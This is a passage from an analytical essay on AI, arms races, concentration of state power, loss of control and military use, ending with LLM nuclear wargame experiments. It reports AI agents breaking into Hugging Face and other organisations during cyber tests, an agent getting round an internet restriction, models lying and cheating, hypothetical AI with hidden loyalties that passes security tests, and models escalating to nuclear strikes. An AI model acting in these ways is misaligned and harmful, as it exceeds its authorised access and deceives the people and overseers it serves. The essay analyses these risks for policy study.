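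If sabotage only delays a rival's project, though, a frightened government will be tempted to escalate. *Against racing to AGI* warns that once projects can resist cyberattacks and sabotage, only the threat of ballistic missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja think conflict is unavoidable anyway if states race without cooperating, and that agreed steps for escalation would make it less chaotic. That is a reasonable argument for talking to rivals early, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would be stable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that it lasts some years, until states can verify what their rivals are doing.

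### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman instead address supporters of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They grant the two beliefs behind such a project, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, but argue that if both are true, the project would endanger the country it was supposed to protect.

The first danger is that a rival will attack the country in the lead. Secrecy doesn't prevent this, because a rival that can't steal the work has more reason to bomb the data centres, and tight security probably means there are fewer of them to hit. If spies can get in, the rival copies the work and the lead shrinks. The leading country could avoid an attack if the rival thought it might still win the race, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

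Losing control of a technology strong enough to defeat every other military would be terrible even without a war. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage is plausible only if AI improves extremely fast, because slower progress would let other countries keep up or intervene. Very fast progress is also the hardest to control. If the project succeeded completely, the few people in charge of the ASI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

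The danger of rivalry doesn't mean that one country should stop on its own. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own artificial superintelligence (ASI), but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, with a result just as bad. A government that cares about survival would go ahead. A believable promise that China will hold back too could change its mind.

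For this reason they call the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did.

Those payoffs also show how much trust a country needs. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%, so even quite poor verification might be enough. But this threshold depends on mutual restraint being worth 10. If it were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above 50%. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma,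 and racing would be the better choice however much the country trusted its rival.

Katzke and Futerman's argument works only on leaders who already believe the dangers are large. A president who thought that ASI would be easy to control and that China would never dare attack would prefer to race while China held back. The argument also applies only to a race to ASI, and they accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without one. The Pentagon's push to get existing commercial models into every office and command post falls outside their argument, though it may still intensify the rivalry.

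### What the companies did in 2026

If competition erodes safety, AI companies should become less cautious when caution would put them at a disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that says what safeguards it must have before it develops more capable models. It had earlier pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to the model's prediction, since the policy now allows the company to continue development when the race is close.

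The summer's events were harder to fit to the model. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused again after an agent got round a restriction on its internet access. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

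The companies made each of these pauses without waiting for a competitor to agree to do the same, so competition doesn't rule out stopping. But they paused only after something had gone wrong, and most of the pauses were partial or lasted only weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold ended. The companies also had selfish reasons to stop, because an agent that breaks into another firm's systems can bring lawsuits and investigations. Rivalry seems to have weakened Anthropic's promise to stop before an accident more than either company's willingness to stop after one. Stopping after an accident offers little protection if the first serious accident is also the catastrophe.

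Company leaders have begun to ask for a way out of the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The other two steps require rivals to act too. This looks more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, at least between Anthropic and OpenAI. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and one strong competitor that doesn't slow down is enough to make the others nervous.

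### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Sceptics think the argument starts from a bad comparison. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 chapter on the AI race, titled "The most dangerous fiction". The objection is partly that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, and that companies develop it mainly to sell. A country benefits by spreading it through its economy and armed forces, which takes years. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spreads gradually, the leader may never gain a decisive military advantage, because others can keep up.

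There may also be no single race to win. Kreps and colleagues cite work by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, who count five separate races between the United States and China alone. A country could lead in one and trail in another, and coming second in most of them would be unpleasant but bearable. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that means low enmity and no finish line. A government that saw the competition this way would have little reason to bomb a rival's data centres.

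This is a strong reply to the case for preventive war, which depends on somebody expecting sudden and total victory. It is a weaker answer to the worry about safety, because commercial rivals can cut corners without any military competition. Brundage says this is already visible among AI companies, and Anthropic's February rewrite suggests he is right. Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't make it easier to restrain either. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, argue that civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart that checking on a rival's weapons would mean looking into its economic and military secrets.

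Calling the competition an arms race may also affect what governments do. A country that thinks it is in an arms race will hide its own work and assume the worst about its rival's. The rival will then have good reason to do the same, even if the comparison was wrong to begin with.

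## The case that unchecked state power is the danger

A government that hides its AI work from a rival also hides it from its own courts, legislature and voters. Some people worry about this secrecy at home more than about the rival. They think AI could let a handful of people rule without everyone else's cooperation, in a democracy as well as a dictatorship.

### Why rulers have needed other people

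A ruler who wants to arrest a crowd needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out the order, and sometimes they won't. In August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that this kind of reluctance restrains today's autocracies, because there is often a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be. He thinks an autocracy that used AI would have no such limit.

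The argument depends on five claims, nearly all of them empirical:

1. Rulers need many people to cooperate. This is about as well established as anything in politics.
2. Those people refuse often enough to matter. The record is mixed. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other officers obeyed.
3. AI will be able to do their work. This is a forecast. Amodei himself says that most of the weapons now in use in Ukraine are not fully autonomous.
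4. AI will obey orders that people would refuse. This depends on how developers train it and who controls them, so it is partly a matter of policy.
5. Nothing else will replace the old check. Engineers, chip suppliers, courts and foreign powers might all still hold a ruler back, which makes this the hardest claim to judge.

AI could make a coup much easier without replacing every soldier. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officers and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 20, that chance rises to 82%. These numbers are invented, and real officers influence one another, so a large plot has a better chance of staying secret than this calculation implies. But the fewer people a plot needs, the fewer there are who might report it. According to Business Today (2026), Amodei warned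 in March that a single person might one day command an army of millions of drones.

### Amodei's four tools

Four uses of AI worry Amodei most:

- **Autonomous weapons.** Millions or billions of armed drones, under the direction of powerful AI, could defeat any army and follow every citizen around.
- **Surveillance.** AI could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
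- **Personalised propaganda.** An AI agent that got to know someone over years could shape all of that person's opinions.
- **Strategic planning.** Amodei calls this a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany. It would advise a ruler on diplomacy, war, research and the economy.

The tools would work better together. The regime could use surveillance to find its opponents and drones to reach them. Propaganda would leave fewer opponents to find, even under repression that would otherwise make most populations rebel. Amodei expects the planner to make better use of the other three tools and probably to find methods he hasn't thought of.

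China already uses AI in surveillance, but the claim about propaganda is much more speculative. Amodei extrapolates from "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to feed a user's delusions, and from people's romantic attachments to chatbots. Those cases suggest that AI can powerfully affect some people, but they are weak evidence that a government could use it to change the beliefs of most of its population.

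Amodei fears China's Communist Party most, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, less democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He ranks democracies second because their safeguards may not work against tools that need so few operators. The Posse Comitatus Act, for example, restricts the use of the American army for policing at home, but a government can break such a law more easily when it doesn't have to persuade troops to take part.

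Other countries might not be able to help. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would be enough, partly because a country could fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which a nuclear threat made sense. Even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a lead over China will protect freedom, because a lead might keep a foreign army away but does nothing to restrain the government that holds it.

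### Coups that need very few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take power in an established democracy.

A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him. This could begin legally, because a military AI that obeys the chain of command without question is in practice loyal to whoever is at the top. People might not notice the danger until that person gave an unlawful order.

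The leader of an AI project could secretly train a system to be loyal to him while it appeared to serve its customers. Military robots with this hidden loyalty could pass every security test and then, once the army had deployed them, carry out a coup for him even if he held no public office.

A few officials or executives could also keep the best models for themselves. If those models were much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and planning, the group could use them to gain enough power to stage a coup.

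Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for both developers and governments:

- Developers should set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups.
- Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, increase oversight of frontier projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers.

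Buying from several suppliers is a good defence against hidden loyalties, because a plotter would have to corrupt more than one company. It is much less useful against open loyalty to a commander, since every supplier will provide unquestioning obedience if the contract requires it.

Sharing the best models also conflicts with ordinary safety practice. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, which kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals but also left a small group with an ability others lacked. Giving courts, legislatures and outside auditors access would reduce that problem without releasing the model to everyone.

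A plotter who uses AI to escape every human check could also lose control of the AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant pointed out that someone who uses AI to seize power must trust it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. That would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

### What would make a tyranny last

Most tyrannies have ended, and a terrible regime that falls after 20 years does less damage than one that never falls. The economist Bryan Caplan discussed this difference in a book chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In a draft he quoted on Econlib (2005), he asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by accident. If by accident, future rulers could learn from history how to hold on to power.

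*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of collapse for totalitarian regimes. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after 12 years. The Soviet and Chinese regimes outlived Stalin and Mao, but the leaders who followed them abandoned the worst of the terror.

Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on succession. Future leaders have to know enough about the outside world to keep their country from falling dangerously behind, but contact with freer countries may destroy their faith in the system they are about to inherit. Anything that solves this problem would therefore be very dangerous, and so would a world with no free countries left.

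AI could solve the problem of succession in the way Hendrycks and colleagues fear, by preserving a regime's methods after the dictator dies. Popular resistance would also be harder without sympathetic soldiers. War and the example of freer countries would still threaten the regime. If Caplan is right, rival states are one of the best protections against permanent tyranny, even though Katzke and Futerman see them as a possible cause of catastrophe. A world government would end the arms race but also remove that protection.

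Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century. A "highly simplified" calculation by 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Both estimates are weak evidence, since Caplan admits to guesswork and 80,000 Hours describes its figure as very uncertain. Caplan made his estimate long before today's AI, and someone who expects AI to be able to replace most police and soldiers within decades would put far more of the risk in this century.

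### The case for watching everyone

The argument so far assumes that a state with too much power is more dangerous than one with too little. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the strongest reason to doubt this in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't keep the method secret or remove the materials from every home, and people acting out of grievance or curiosity would destroy many cities. Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, but nobody knew that before physicists had worked out how to make them.

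His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
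- People and states have very varied motives, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global GDP falls by more than half and stays that low for over a decade.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million can't be deterred by threats of punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000. He estimates that halving their number might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because some weapons might need only one willing user. The state would have to catch people while they were still preparing.

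Bostrom describes a system that could do this, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global GDP, and Bostrom thinks it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

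Bostrom considers his hypothesis an open question and doesn't recommend that governments build the surveillance he describes. He deliberately says almost nothing about its drawbacks. But if one person working in a kitchen could destroy a city, many people who now value their privacy would, with good reason, want the state to watch their neighbours.

Robin Hanson, another economist, is sceptical in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018) that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and he warns against relying too much on governance. Caplan objects to the remedy because he thinks people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could prepare the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. Bostrom's own argument strengthens this objection. He accepts that watching individuals won't stop states from attacking each other and that preventing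 wars would require strong global governance. In a world with both mass surveillance and strong global governance, people would have no private life in which to begin resisting, and no free rival state would exist outside the system.

Governments could also try much narrower measures first. Bostrom suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. Amodei thinks a biological attack by a small group could kill millions, but he wants safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. The case for making everyone wear a camera is weak if the government doesn't check DNA orders for dangerous viruses.

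The difficult case is a weapon that narrow measures can't stop. Bostrom says the surveillance system might sometimes have to exist before the weapon does, when nobody could yet prove the system was necessary. Waiting for proof could lead to a billion deaths, while building the system without proof could create a permanent tyranny to guard against a weapon that nobody ever invents. As long as narrower measures remain untried, building too early looks like the worse mistake, because humanity could recover from many of the disasters that meet Bostrom's definition.

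### One national project or several

Governments face a smaller version of this choice when they consider merging their leading AI companies into a single national project. The companies would stop racing each other, so they would have less reason to cut corners on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 0.5 and everyone's capability known, going from five teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. A country with four leading companies and one foreign rival could get that reduction by merging the four.

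But the rival might see the new project as a military programme. If enmity then rose to 1, the chance of disaster with two teams would return to 67%. The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, so it can't represent companies that are friendlier with each other than with a foreign government. But it does show that the merger might not make the race safer.

The effect on power is easier to predict. A single project would put the best models under one chain of command, so the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear would be part of the design. No domestic competitor could build a comparable model to check the project's work, and an employee who objected would have nowhere else to do the same job.

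Oversight by people outside the executive could help. In his essay on policy, Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons be bound by court orders and legislation, perhaps with a judge or legal panel in control of an off switch. He also wants to ban their domestic use. Similar rules could apply to a national project, though its managers would be tempted to keep outsiders away for fear of foreign spies.

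Keeping the companies separate isn't completely safe either. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or companies, and cites the East India Company as a business that took on the powers of a state. Still, the merger would certainly concentrate power and might not slow the race, so its supporters should have to show that the rival would slow down too.

### Whether rulers could really do without people

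An AI police state would need people to make chips, run power stations and repair drones. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. Foreign suppliers could therefore slow the growth of a state that can't make enough of its own. They would have less influence once the state had the hardware, because its data centres could keep running without new deliveries.

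Engineers could refuse to help, as soldiers have. But there are far fewer engineers than soldiers, so a ruler could pay them well and watch them closely. AI is also taking over some of their work. Amodei reports that models write all or almost all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. Engineers probably have the most influence now, while the systems are still being built, and refusing in ten years may matter much less.

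Dictators also tend to be badly informed. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to tell him the truth, and AI might not fix this. Better surveillance could reveal what people say in private, but people who know they are being watched will learn to say safe things everywhere. If officials train a model on censored reports, its advice will repeat their mistakes. Bad information could bring a regime down sooner, but it could also lead a ruler with a drone army into a war he can't win. It therefore limits how long a tyranny lasts more than how much harm the tyranny does.

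The last objection is about the people giving the warnings. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Amodei's position strange because he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI, yet that danger is part of his reason for helping to arm the American government. The Decoder reports that other critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition.

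Fortune (2026) noted that Amodei had worried about catastrophic risks from AI for years, so he probably didn't invent these concerns to win a Pentagon contract. He also fears that China could use AI to conquer other countries, which would give those countries a reason to arm even if Chinese citizens suffered most. He wants laws that would restrict his own government, including one to stop it from buying Americans' data in bulk.

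The critics' argument about timing is stronger. Amodei wants democracies to have both the weapons and limits on them, but the weapons are arriving first. He thinks the American constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in a public place, and the Pentagon's standard of "any lawful use" would not rule that out. Hegseth gave his AI projects six months to produce a first demonstration, while Amodei says Congress can take several years to pass a law.

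## The case that the main danger lies elsewhere

Supporters of faster AI development, critics of the AI race and people who fear state power all assume that somebody will control advanced AI and that it could quickly change who holds power. Other critics think nobody would control a superintelligence, whichever country built it. Others worry more about the unreliable AI that armies use today, or expect institutions to adopt AI too slowly for power to shift suddenly.

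### Loss of control first

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that artificial superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. If they are right, it makes no difference whether an American or a Chinese company builds it, and rivalry matters mainly because it makes both hurry.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could lead to wars, new biological weapons and police states, and that these could be worse than anything in history. But they think humanity would probably survive them, whereas it might never recover from an AI system that could permanently take power away from people.

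They expect this because engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts up to trillions of numbers, and nobody can edit them to give the model a particular goal. Today's models still fall for jailbreaks, cheat on tasks and lie to users, although their developers try to prevent it. Scher and colleagues think preventing these failures is much easier than controlling a superintelligence, which people might get only one chance to do.

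Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI paper, rated four ways in which governments might respond:

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt on frontier AI | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
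| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt does at least as well as every alternative in each column, so even someone who cared only about war should choose it. But Barnett and Scher made these judgements themselves, assuming that governments succeed in carrying out the halt.

Even then, Scher and colleagues see a medium risk of tyranny. Governments enforcing a halt would have to track chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

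That answer reveals a weakness in the claim that it doesn't matter who builds the system. The claim holds only if control is almost certain to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that it would. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, but that leaves a 90% chance that humanity survives. If people keep control in most of those cases, it matters a great deal who they are. A careful developer might also face a much lower chance of disaster than a reckless one.

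A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last matters most for national security, because a nuclear war or a coup involving much weaker AI could happen first.

On the book's website, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* argues that dealing with other AI problems doesn't deal with superintelligence. That is true, but preventing superintelligence doesn't solve those other problems either. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would preserve access to current AI applications, so a halt could prevent superintelligence and still leave governments with today's targeting and surveillance software.

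### Present harm first

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the debate about catastrophe has drawn attention away from the AI that militaries were already using for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. They say policymakers have concentrated on whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker is at the messaging service Signal.

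Khlaaf and colleagues give the example of the American executive order of 2023, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Almost no model was that large in 2024, so the requirement didn't cover the models that militaries were using. Commercial models also learn from people's personal data, which could help an army or its enemy identify and track individuals. The researchers suggest keeping military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

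Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used fears of an arms race and extinction to replace established safety engineering with vaguer tests.

The first step in established safety engineering is to determine how much risk the public will accept. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, helped develop this method. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the risk people accept in ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept.

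Engineers then turn the public's tolerance into a target for a particular system. One common scale, the Safety Integrity Level, limits how often a safety function may fail when needed. The last column below shows roughly how many realistic trials in a row a system must pass to give 95% confidence that it meets the upper limit, calculated by dividing three by that limit.

| Level | Allowed chance of failure when needed | Trials without a failure |
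|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A computer could run 30,000 trials within the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for fielding new models. Making those trials realistic is harder, because an enemy will try to create situations the testers never imagined.

The American military has its own standard, MIL-STD-882, which tells engineers to remove hazards where they can, reduce the rest, and judge the remaining risk against set thresholds. Developers of critical systems often present their evidence in a safety case, which argues that a system is safe enough for one use in one setting. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term for much looser claims, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without specifying a failure rate or a setting.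 They compare general AI benchmarks to a single safety test for every kind of vehicle, whereas aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design.

The paper's evidence that arms-race talk lowers standards consists mostly of changed definitions and official rhetoric. It also cites Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate these models. The task force ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, published after the paper, is much better evidence because it cites a race and lets a board waive testing rules.

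The critique is less convincing when applied to people who fear extinction. Khlaaf and Myers West group companies that sell AI to the military with safety organisations, even though MIRI wants those companies to stop. Starr's limit would also support MIRI's case. A 10% chance of extinction over a century is an average yearly risk of one in 1,000 for each person, ten times his upper limit. Even a 1% chance would only just meet it. Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison with the nuclear industry.

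Khlaaf and Myers West would object that nobody can verify the 10%, whereas engineers can test a targeting system. That is a good reason to insist on the tests, but a danger can be large even if nobody can measure it. Some of what they called speculative in 2025 has since happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that AI could carry out a real attack. The agents also acted without authorisation, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that these systems aren't dependable enough for war.

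### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical that better AI will quickly bring more power. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Once a better model exists, companies still have to turn it into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

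Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. If that holds for armies, rivals would have time to catch up and little reason to attack preventively. But Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI from their analysis, partly because so much of it is secret, so anyone who extends their argument to war has to justify doing so.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this view. Many of the 111 American national security practitioners surveyed for it described an establishment that struggles to absorb AI. Slow, outdated purchasing made up roughly a quarter of the answers about what holds the military back. Other answers included data trapped in separate systems, a shortage of skilled staff, and leaders with almost no tolerance for a failed programme. One respondent thought that the military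 with "the highest learning rate" would win even if its AI was slightly worse.

Hegseth's strategy is meant to remove these obstacles. Giving three million people access to commercial models is fast by government standards, though access alone doesn't show that anyone fights differently. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends partly on people being cautious about dangerous uses. The Pentagon now treats some of that caution as a barrier, and an army can adopt AI faster if it accepts more accidents.

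The 2026 data on AI capabilities fit less well with a slow shift in power, especially in cyber operations. Of the 42 people who answered the survey's cybersecurity section, 92% thought AI agents could already find software flaws by themselves. An attacker with such an agent doesn't have to wait for the victim to buy new software or retrain its staff. Defenders who are slow to adopt AI can even make things worse by leaving more flaws for attackers to find.

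A small group trying to seize power could also avoid much of the delay, since it wouldn't need to modernise a whole army. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much more persuasive about economies and large armed forces than about hacking or a coup.

### What national security practitioners think

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions. Of the 111 who completed it, 87% were current or former US government employees. They answered more than 70 questions about timelines, war, policy and their own specialties. The institute offered them $150 each.

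Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this method probably attracted people who already considered AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in it, campaigns against the risks of advanced AI and published a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its involvement is another reason not to treat the answers as the view of the whole profession, though it doesn't make them false. All the respondents were based in the United States and saw the answer options in the same order.

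Twenty-six percent of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% put the chance at 5% or more. A majority thought the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years was below 1%.

The survey also asked how much risk respondents would accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. In its foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired general write that a majority already put the risk at or above their own limit. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is less than a third of the full sample. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and nine put the two in the same range. Of those asked about an acceptable limit, 24% said they were too uncertain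 to name one.

Respondents were much more worried about losing control than about extinction. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. The institute's web page misreports this estimate as the share of respondents who expect a loss of control. If the answers are consistent, most respondents, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, think people would survive a loss of control.

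The catastrophe question didn't cover how the deaths would happen, so the answers don't show whether war, misuse or loss of control is the greatest danger. When respondents ranked threats to American national security, 72% put adversaries' misuse of AI in their top three, compared with 39% for people gradually handing over decisions to AI. On a separate question about China, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation and 7% expected AI to reduce that risk.

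In the survey, 96% of respondents wanted a rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI autonomously control nuclear command systems. A similar prohibition on AI in mass surveillance had the least support of any limit, at 52%.

The questions about putting AI into nuclear command systems went to a smaller group of 42, mostly specialists in defence and in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Half thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 21% had a positive view, and 29% were neutral or had mixed views. They worried most about mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations and about automation bias under time pressure, and 62% put each of these in their top three concerns. Almost none thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

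## Whether AI advice would push a crisis towards nuclear war

The nuclear specialists in that survey worried most about mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations. To see what such recommendations might look like, researchers have tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in invented crises. In some experiments the models hardly ever choose a nuclear strike, and in others they nearly always do. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the crisis.

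### Twenty-one games between nuclear powers

The best-known experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match.

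The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne adapted them from the escalation ladder of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who ranked the steps towards all-out war. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets near the fighting, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland and cities.

| Part of the ladder | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | A symbolic gesture of restraint; complete surrender |
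| Status quo | 1 | All forces return to where they were before the crisis |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | Sanctions; all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | Moving tactical weapons forward; one tactical strike |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | Several tactical strikes; a threat to destroy major cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

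At least one side reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, and strategic threats in 76%. A side launched all-out nuclear war three times. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. Returning to the starting positions was the mildest action any of them took, and it made up about 7% of choices. Nuclear moves, from announcements to strikes, made the opponent de-escalate only 25% of the time.

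Payne's 95% figure is the share of games in which a model chose any option from a tactical strike upwards. Two of the higher options are threats against cities, so some of these games may not have included a nuclear strike. Leaving out each game's last turn, the models chose options at or above the threshold in 28 of about 600 decisions, or roughly 5%. But if every decision in a long crisis carried an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold, a leader who made 20 decisions would cross it at least once 64% of the time.

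GPT-5.2 escalated far more often when games had a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold in every game and won six out of eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two out of six with one, partly because it kept expecting GPT-5.2 to hold back.

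The deadlines probably had an effect of their own, although Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate them from the stories that came with them. The models read in one deadline scenario that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". But the text of a third, a contest over mineral deposits, didn't mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still crossed the threshold in both of its games there. On the last turn of one, it justified a tactical strike by writing that it was behind and had "no future turn to recover".

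### A war that neither side chose

In one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, both models were told that their opponent wanted to overthrow their government and that they had 20 turns. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of the game. On turn 17 it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18 it threatened a nuclear strike but launched only a conventional offensive.

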